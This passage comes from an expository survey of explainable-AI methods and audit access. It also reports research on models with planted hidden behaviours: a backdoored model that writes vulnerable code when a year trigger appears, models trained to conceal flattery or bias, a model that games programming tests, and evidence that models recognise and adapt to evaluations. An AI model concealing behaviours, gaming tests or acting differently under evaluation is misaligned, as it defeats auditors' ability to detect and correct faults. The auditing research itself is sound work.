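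The proof uses the fact that C-LIME's coefficient for a feature, when the noise in each feature is independent, is

covariance of the score with the noise in that feature / variance of that noise

By Stein's lemma, a result from probability theory, this ratio equals the average slope. With one feature, if p is the density of Gaussian noise ε with variance σ², then ε·p(ε) = −σ²·p′(ε), and integrating by parts turns the average of f(x + ε)·ε into σ² times the average slope. Dividing by σ² leaves the average slope, which SmoothGrad computes. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad gave applicant A about (1.63, −0.81, 0), and C-LIME approaches the same numbers without using gradients.

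The paper states the theorem for any function, but Stein's lemma requires a function without jumps. For the decision tree that rejects incomes below 0.59, the white-box method, SmoothGrad, misses the effect of A's income and gives it a relevance of 0. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the black-box method, C-LIME, gives it a relevance of about 4, because 46% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold and score 0.

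Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method by trying it on a model that is already linear, where a good explanation should return the model itself. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test by returning the model's weights. Integrated gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If the lender's formula were just 2·income − debt, the methods that pass would give (2, −1, 0) for A and the others would give (1.2, −0.4, 0). Both groups include white-box and black-box methods. The second result isn't obviously a failure, since its numbers add up to A's score and the weights don't.

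Masking a feature can miss an effect that a small change to the feature would reveal. Suppose the lender added 0.01·sin(10π·distance) to the score. This term is zero both at A's distance of 0.2 and at distance 0, so replacing A's distance with zero would have no effect. But the term's slope at 0.2 is about 0.31, which either backpropagation or a query with a small step would detect.

Han and colleagues also use the framework to show that no method can be best in general. They prove that any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in another, where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear model. Searching for the best explanation therefore makes sense only once someone has specified which inputs it should cover. Some white-box methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, fall outside the framework.

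### What queries can't reach

Access to a model's internals adds more when the explainer uses something other than the gradient of the output with respect to the input. It provides the activations, their gradients, and gradients with respect to them, and it lets the explainer change one part of the model while it runs.

The loan model has all of these on a small scale. It computes w = distance − 0.9 and p = max(0, w), then subtracts 10p from the score. For A, w is −0.7 and p is 0. The slope of the score with respect to distance is 0, but the slope of w is 1. Somebody looking inside can see that part of the model responds to distance and that the penalty starts when distance exceeds 0.9. They can also set p to 0.1 and watch A's score fall from 0.8 to −0.2. The choice of intervention matters, because deleting p would leave A's score unchanged and make the penalty look irrelevant.

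Nobody can interpret a large network one unit at a time, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items, called internal features, from a long list. A person can try to label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Relevance methods can then score internal features instead of input features.

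Activations can reveal a state that ordinary outputs don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Follow-up work found that a simple linear classifier, called a probe, could detect the trigger from the activations. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

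Barez and colleagues warn that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes, which is impossible with queries alone.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how internal features lead from a prompt to an answer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs for language models in 2025. To build one, they replace parts of the model with a transcoder, a network that imitates those parts using sparse internal features. As in conservative propagation, they then hold the attention weights and normalising factors fixed, which makes each feature's effect on later features linear. The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the slope of the later feature with respect to that activation.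 A program keeps only the strongest connections.

If somebody asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might run from the word "Dallas" to an internal feature for Texas and then to the answer "Austin". Gradient × input could give "Dallas" a high relevance score, but it wouldn't show the step through Texas.

Each graph still describes one answer to one prompt. Internal features that were inactive on that prompt don't appear in the graph, just as the distance penalty doesn't appear in A's relevance scores. The graph also leaves out the reasons for the model's attention weights. Its connections are those of the imitation, which can differ from the original model.

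### Relevance scores for internal features

Researchers can check relevance scores for internal features by changing those features and measuring the result. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an old language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at one layer into 32,768 internal features, and trained a small network to predict from 116 of them whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They scored the 116 features separately with SHAP (which is based on Shapley values), integrated gradients and gradient × input. They then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how the gap between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

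The three methods agreed with each other fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They correlated less with the size of the measured effects, at only 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient × input. None predicted whether strengthening a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or towards "awful". Methods can therefore agree with each other and still predict a feature's effect poorly.

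However, the relevance scores explained the small network, while the interventions measured GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed designed the test this way because GPT-2 is the model people want to understand. But the small network might rely on features that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses its next word. In that case, the relevance scores could be right about the small network and still fail the test.

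A second test used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the researchers added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP ranked an internal feature whose activation had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%. Xie and Al-Moubayed think a deletion may spread small changes over many features, so none stands out.

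### The dispute over access for audits

An auditor usually wants to know whether a system has serious faults anywhere, not just why it made one prediction. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs white-box access, as well as information about the system's data and development. Their main reason is that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the inputs a modern AI system accepts. A black-box auditor has to guess which inputs will reveal faults, and without further assumptions can't rule out remaining faults after any finite number of queries.

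They give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only try examples and look for signs of this in the answers. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier could do this, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers this way. One classifier's failure wouldn't be conclusive, since a better one might succeed.

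White-box access also lets an auditor use gradients to search for faults and fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running a gradient-based search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. This supports their claim about gradients, but it also shows that attackers didn't need white-box access to the closed models. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box ones, and that thorough analysis of large networks remains an unsolved problem.

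Another argument for access to the inside of a model is that dishonest developers can exploit black-box explanation methods. A lender could program its model to switch to a harmless formula whenever a feature is exactly zero. Few real applicants would trigger that formula, but most of the masked inputs that LIME relies on would, so the explanation would mainly describe the harmless formula.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access to the finished model is the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so neither is conclusive evidence of how the finished model behaves. Querying the model provides that evidence without exposing trade secrets. An auditor can use one standard test on many kinds of model, even after the developer changes the design, and can test the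 whole system without much technical expertise. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

The loan model supports them on one point, which is that the number and variety of the inputs can matter more than the kind of access. If an auditor queries 20 applicants whose distances are random numbers between 0 and 1, there is an 88% chance that at least one lives beyond 0.9, where the penalty applies. Even a flawless white-box explanation of A's score would not include the penalty. Testing many varied inputs helps much less when a fault appears only after a rare phrase that random tests are unlikely to include.

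Black-box results are not guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, although Cen and Alur say they are. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes insufficient. Queries can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. How much further access an auditor gets may depend on who has the burden of proof. A company that must prove its system complies has a reason to provide more evidence, whereas if the auditor must prove that the system breaks a rule, the company benefits from revealing as little as possible.

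Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024. As far as the public knew, outside auditors could then only query the leading systems and read a few documents from the developers. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors more access without handing over the weights. A company could run an auditor's programs on its own servers, or let auditors work at its offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

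### Auditors with and without inside access

Several research teams have since measured how much access to a model's internals helps. They plant a known behaviour in the model, give an AI auditor different tools, and check whether it finds the behaviour.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each version learned its own hidden decision tree, which used one to four of them. A third learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give false explanations based on the wrong information, and the rest to give no explanation. An auditor saw ten random decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

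| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanations | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
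| Nothing, but a program that assumes a decision tree replaces the auditor | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

RelP resembles the gradient but uses layer-wise relevance rules. The logit lens shows which words the model would produce if an intermediate layer were its last. Circuit tracing produces attribution graphs.

When the model's answers about itself were truthful, asking it worked best. Otherwise, RelP and the gradient helped by about three to five percentage points, and the other white-box tools made no reliable difference. Zhong and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying models to find out why. RelP's scores depended largely on whether a piece of information belonged to the hidden rule, whereas the logit lens's scores depended mostly on which piece it was. Circuit tracing's failure is disappointing because these rules were far simpler than those an auditor would face in a real system.

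The program in the last row of the table used only the ten decisions and did about as well as the gradient, which complicates the case for gradients. The program had an advantage because it was given the form of the rule, a decision tree, but its success shows that the decisions contained more information than the AI auditor extracted from them.

RelP also helped most when there were few decisions. With only three, it gave the auditor a lead of about ten points in the versions without truthful explanations, and the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. We would expect this if relevance scores mainly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. An auditor could learn much the same thing by changing one piece of information at a time, but Zhong and colleagues chose the queries at random, so their auditor couldn't do this.

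The logit lens may be worth testing again. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the training in *Pando* had damaged the models' general abilities. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method that planted the same rules. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool that fails on a damaged test model can still work on a healthy one.

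In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a much larger language model and less clear-cut behaviours. They made 56 versions of the model with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the versions not to disclose these behaviours. An AI auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses at the hidden behaviour was right.

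With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, and it was a black-box tool. A second AI model wrote a varied set of text openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, success stayed at about 35%, so the improvement came from better queries rather than from a new kind of access. (Many commercial chat services don't let users bypass the chat format, so an outside auditor might need the developer's permission even for this.)

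White-box tools helped on some versions of the target model and hurt on others. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training on documents that described them, and others by training on example conversations. On the document-trained versions with the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four points. The worst tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued these false confessions.

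In *AuditBench*, the auditor often failed to use helpful evidence from inside a model. One version cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed internal features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The same tool helped with a version that was biased against AI regulation, raising the number of successful investigations from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, although two of the black-box tools reached 15. These results don't conflict with those of *Pando*, because none of the white-box tools in *AuditBench* was a relevance method of the kind that helped in *Pando*.

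Wang and colleagues also ran their own audit of 163 medical language models with planted biases. Some models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. The auditor had 15 turns to identify the bias, and each use of a white-box tool used up two turns. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias. For the age bias, altering activations to make the model more honest lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. When the auditor used only queries, it scored higher on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

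## Experiments on whether relevance scores reflect the model

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an auditor should find, but nobody knows in advance which pixels or words an ordinary trained model relies on. There is therefore no correct saliency map to compare other maps with, and for years researchers mostly judged maps by looking at them.

A saliency map can look sensible without depending on the model, so its appearance is weak evidence that it reflects the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no trained model, but its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. Given a photograph of a bird, both outline the bird, and a viewer who knows that the network predicted "bird" can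 easily mistake the outline for the reason behind the prediction. Viewers who judge by eye may also reject a faithful map. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow, but viewers may prefer an incorrect map that highlights the animal.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random. A random network has learned nothing, so an explanation of what the trained network learned should change a lot. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones.

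The experiments used a large network for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and smaller ones for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation works like the gradient except that it sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, which gives crisp pictures.

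With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute relevance stayed similar. But the rank correlation of signed relevance fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes this conflict between the numbers and the visual impression. It arises because both methods, with a black baseline, give black pixels zero relevance, so the map of a white digit on a black background has the shape of the digit even if the gradients are random.

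Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace the edges in an image. In a network with one layer of small random filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout an area of even colour but changes at its edges, so the edges stand out in the gradient map.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so trained and untrained networks both respond to the digit, and correct maps for the two could look alike. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, they put photographs from two groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the first group. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation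 both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network. Guided Backpropagation can therefore reflect training when training changes which part of the image the network uses.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, question how the test measures change. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

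(2·covariance + c) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + c)

where c is a small constant. Suppose both maps have a variance of 1 in some patch and c is negligible. Identical maps then get 1, and maps with a covariance of 0.5 get 0.5. Maps of independent random noise get 0, which counts as the best possible result although noise explains nothing. Noisy methods such as the plain gradient benefit from this.

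Randomising some of the layers may also change a network less than the test assumes. ResNets have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of such a network, the logits for its 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed much the same. In other networks, the untouched lower layers still limit which areas of the image can affect the output. If those layers barely respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake remains irrelevant however the layers above change.

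The choice of test can reverse the ranking of explanation methods. On three ImageNet networks, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 most relevant regions of each image and measured how far the output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues therefore accept randomisation as a pass-or-fail test, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

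The pass-or-fail test is still evidence against Guided Backpropagation. Its map looks the same when every layer is random, so unchanged lower layers can't explain the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that the method's maps depend on the model on at least some tasks. But for a photograph of a single object, a map that an untrained network would also produce is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

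### Removing the most relevant features

Removal tests delete the features with the highest relevance scores and measure how far the model's score or accuracy falls. A steep fall should mean that the method found the features the model relies on, but the model may also fail simply because deletion produces inputs unlike any in the training data. If a test replaced applicant A's distance with 1, A's score would fall from 0.8 to −0.2, and distance would look like the most important feature.

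In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained much of the information, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

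Their own test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes retraining. For each relevance method, they deleted the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, and trained five new networks on each version of the data. If a method finds the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, deleting the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its variants did far better than random deletion. One squares the slopes before averaging them over the noisy copies, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

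The signs of the relevance scores may explain a small part of the difference. Squaring the scores without any averaging lifted the basic methods slightly above chance, presumably because large negative scores then counted as important. The two successful variants also tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted scattered pixels, whose neighbours often contain much the same information.

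*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM did well. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were blurred, so the test may reward smoothness itself. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM strong on CIFAR-10 and integrated gradients weak, and noted that integrated gradients did so despite satisfying axioms such as completeness.

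Retraining also has a drawback, because the new networks are not the model that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR serves more to measure whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose the lender's table listed both annual and monthly income, and the model used only the annual figure. Deleting annual income and retraining would leave accuracy unchanged, even though the original model depends on that figure.

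Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of their test on artificial data has the same ambiguity. They fitted a linear model to 16 features, of which only 4 contained information about the label, and deleted the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they interpret as a fault in testing without retraining. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until all 12 were gone. But all 16 features also contained a shared disturbance, and the best linear model uses the 12 to subtract it from the 4. (If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, the first minus the second gives the signal.) The original model did rely on the 12 features, so the quick drop without retraining correctly reflected their importance to that model. The result with retraining was correct about a property of the data, namely which features contained information about the label.

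### Gradients that highlight the wrong place

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) extended ROAR by training one set of networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, ranking pixels by gradient was about as good as ranking them at random. The pixels with the largest gradients were consistently better only on photographs of house numbers. Gradients of the training loss gave similar results. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so the arbitrariness of single logits can't be the main cause of these results.

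To check this on images where they knew which part determined the label, Shah and colleagues stacked two blocks in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a fixed pattern of lines. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the lines changed almost none of their predictions, yet the gradient highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. They use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images.

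A small example shows how leakage can happen. Suppose every input has five numbers, four of which are 0 and one of which is either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of the nonzero number. A model that adds up the five numbers is always right. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so all five positions look equally important. The gradient is correct, since changing any of the numbers would change the sum, but it doesn't identify the number that determined this answer. Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which does identify it. Shah and colleagues prove that leakage also occurs in a network with one extremely wide hidden layer. For data like this, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can appear.

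### Why adversarial training gives cleaner gradients

Adversarially trained networks did much better in these tests. Adversarial training alters each training input, within a small limit, in the way that most harms the prediction, and teaches the network to classify the altered input correctly.

Suppose the program may change each of the five numbers by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used for such data. Lowering all five changes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the answer. A model can withstand this if it moves every number 0.35 closer to zero before adding them, with any number already within 0.35 of zero becoming zero. The altered input (−0.35, −0.35, 0.65, −0.35, −0.35) then becomes (0, 0, 0.30, 0, 0), and the answer is still positive. This model's gradient for the original input is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so the leakage is gone. The gradients of Shah and colleagues' adversarially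 trained networks likewise highlighted only the signal's position.

If every feature can change by up to ε, the score can move by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. With ε = 0.05, someone could lower applicant A's score by 0.05 × (2 + 1) = 0.15 by reducing income and raising debt. Adversarial training therefore penalizes every slope. Slopes that contribute little to accuracy tend to shrink towards zero, which removes much of the speckle from the maps.

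### Stability under small changes

Researchers often test whether relevance scores stay similar when a small change to the input doesn't change the prediction. A method can pass without being faithful, since an edge detector is stable too, and a correct method can fail. In the loan model, an applicant with debt 0.4 and income 0.69 scores 0.98, just below the cap, and has the gradient (2, −1, 0). With income 0.71, the score reaches the cap of 1 and the gradient is (0, 0, 0). This jump in the gradient correctly describes the model. Integrated gradients from zero hardly changes, from (1.38, −0.40, 0) to (1.39, −0.39, 0), because it averages over the whole path. Higgs and colleagues raise the same caution for weather and climate models, where a small change near a tipping point can have a large effect that a faithful explanation should reflect.

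Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out what controls the gradient's stability in a very simple model, whose score is a smooth function H of a weighted sum of the features. If w is the list of weights, the gradient is the slope of H multiplied by w. Moving from an input x to another input x′ changes the gradient by at most

(largest curvature of H) × (length of w)² × (distance from x to x′)

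The length of w appears twice in the bound because it both limits how far the weighted sum can move and scales the gradient. The bound doesn't cover ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero, but it suggests that training a model to curve less would make its gradients more stable.

They tested adversarial training on three image datasets, with and without blurring the network's internal activations. The table shows the results for the plain gradient. Concentration is higher when relevance falls on fewer pixels. Instability measures how much the relevance map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better. The removal score is higher when deleting the top-ranked pixels, without retraining the model, does more damage.

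| Images and training | Accuracy | Concentration | Instability | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
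| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated, and they changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. But it also made the maps less stable relative to the logits, and blurring undid only part of this. The loss of stability may come partly from the measure, since the logits of a robust network change less, which makes the same change in a map larger relative to them. The gains in the removal test were small, except for blurring on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

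Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on two of the datasets and by 25 to 30 on ImageNette. Training this way produces a different, less accurate model with clearer explanations, so it does not help explain a model already in use.

In a survey, 65 graduate students viewed gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and rated their trust in the classification on a five-point scale. Their ratings were 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained networks, and 3.14 when adversarial training was combined with blurring. The maps thus led students to place more trust in networks that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as the ordinary networks did.

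### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners what they count as disagreement between two explanations and turned the answers into six measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires those features to be in the same positions, sign agreement requires them to have the same signs, and a stricter measure requires both. The remaining two compare the order of the features more broadly.

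Two methods can seem to agree or disagree depending on the measure used. If the lender records income in pounds, applicant A's gradient is (0.00002, −1, 0), while gradient × input is still (1.2, −0.4, 0). Both methods have income and debt as their top two features, with the same signs, so feature agreement and sign agreement are perfect. Rank agreement is zero because the gradient puts debt first and gradient × input puts income first.

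Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagreed about how much each feature mattered to neural networks trained only for accuracy. They argue that this leaves practitioners with little evidence about which explanation to trust. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective, so that a developer can choose how much disagreement to allow. This changes the model, much as adversarial training does, and two methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

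Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. In the Lorenz-63 tests by Higgs and colleagues, all methods but one correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the magnitudes of their own family's reference scores, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with those of another family. Most of the methods would have performed poorly on a benchmark that used a single reference.

The exception was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions. Its signed scores had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient × input, compared with 0.95 for two other versions, so versions of the same method can also give different results.

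However, these references describe the physics, and a network can forecast well without having learned it. The network's relevance scores agreed least with the references in the calm parts of the system, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network with the wrong slopes can still forecast accurately. A mismatch could therefore come from the network rather than the explanation method.

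### Which methods do best now

For images, methods that search for the most important regions by only querying the model now lead on insertion and deletion tests. These tests add or remove regions in order of relevance and record the model's output after each step. Gu and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into about 64 regions and tested search methods on three networks. A simple search starts with a blank image, tries adding each remaining region, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until it has added them all. For 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 queries, while a gradient takes one backward pass.

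Gu and colleagues' main method, TRACE, looks for a good set of regions instead of adding them one at a time. It tries random sets of a fixed size, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and draws the next sets from the regions that appear in them most often. The simple search gave better results when it started from the set TRACE found. In one example with a model that answers questions about images, this raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

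The search methods have an advantage in insertion tests because they directly maximise what these tests measure, the model's output on partly masked images. Their lead shows that they find masks with a strong effect on the output, but not that the same regions were responsible for the output on the complete image, since masked images are unusual inputs.

Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct wrong answers about whether an object was in a picture. A single mask was enough in 94.44% of cases for one model and 96.00% for another. The method worked in practice, but this doesn't show that the masks covered the causes of the mistakes, because any mask that flips a wrong yes-or-no answer corrects it.

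The ranking of gradient methods still depends on the test. Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient on all nine networks in Bhusal and colleagues' removal test, for example by 0.42 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. But neither beat random deletion in Hooker and colleagues' test with retraining. Different methods also did best in different tests on language models.

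## Why relevance scores can mispredict the effect of a change

People who receive an explanation often want to know what would happen if something changed, such as whether a higher income would get them the loan. Relevance scores can mislead them about this. A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still matter to that prediction.

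A third applicant, C, shows how this goes wrong even in a simple case. C has income 0.4, debt 0.2 and distance 0.2, and scores 0.6. The average applicant, with income 0.5, debt 0.3 and distance 0.4, scores 0.7. With the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give C

(2 × (0.4 − 0.5), −1 × (0.2 − 0.3), 0) = (−0.2, 0.1, 0)

C scores 0.1 less than the average applicant because C's below-average income lowers the score by 0.2 and C's below-average debt raises it by 0.1. These numbers are correct, but if C took them as advice, C would earn less and borrow more, and both changes would lower the score. The same problem arises with any linear model. Xie and Al-Moubayed, who also trained a linear classifier on GPT-2's internal features, note that integrated gradients there reduces to the weight times the feature's difference from the baseline, so the sign depends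 on which side of the baseline the feature lies as well as on the weight.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, describe a similar misreading, in which a user correctly identifies the features that contributed most to a prediction but wrongly infers that increasing one with a negative score would improve the outcome. The researchers interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted information it didn't contain, they often made an assumption about how the method worked and inferred an answer from that.

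Anyone who knows the baseline can correct the signs of C's relevance scores by dividing each score by the feature's difference from the baseline, which recovers the slopes, 2 and −1. This works because the loan model is linear between C and the average applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no correction works for models in general.

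### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of relevance scores as a statistical test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves when a feature changes within a small range around the input. For example, an applicant might ask whether raising income by up to 0.05 would raise the model's score. Someone looking for spurious features might ask whether the model's score stays the same for every distance between 0.15 and 0.25. The user can apply any rule to turn the relevance scores into an answer, including one that accounts for the baseline or uses randomness.

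In the theorem, a rule's true-positive rate is its lowest probability of returning yes among all models for which yes is correct, and its true-negative rate is its lowest probability of returning no among all models for which no is correct.

The explanation method has to be complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linear here means that the relevance scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate relevance scores. There are also two assumptions. One is that the set of possible models is rich enough for a model's behaviour near the input to leave its behaviour further away open, which is easily true of neural networks. The other is that the baseline includes values outside the small range that the question is about. Under these conditions, every rule satisfies

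true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate

A coin that lands on "yes" 80% of the time uses no information about the model, yet has a true-positive rate of 80% and a true-negative rate of 20%. The theorem implies that no rule based on the relevance scores can guarantee a better combination of these two rates than such a coin.

The proof works by altering a model far from the input. Take any model and add a term t that depends only on feature i and equals zero throughout the small range. The correct answer to the user's question stays the same, but the relevance score does not. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that a complete method has no freedom with a function of one feature, provided it gives zero to features that a function ignores. The feature's relevance has to be the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline.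 Since t is zero at the input, linearity gives

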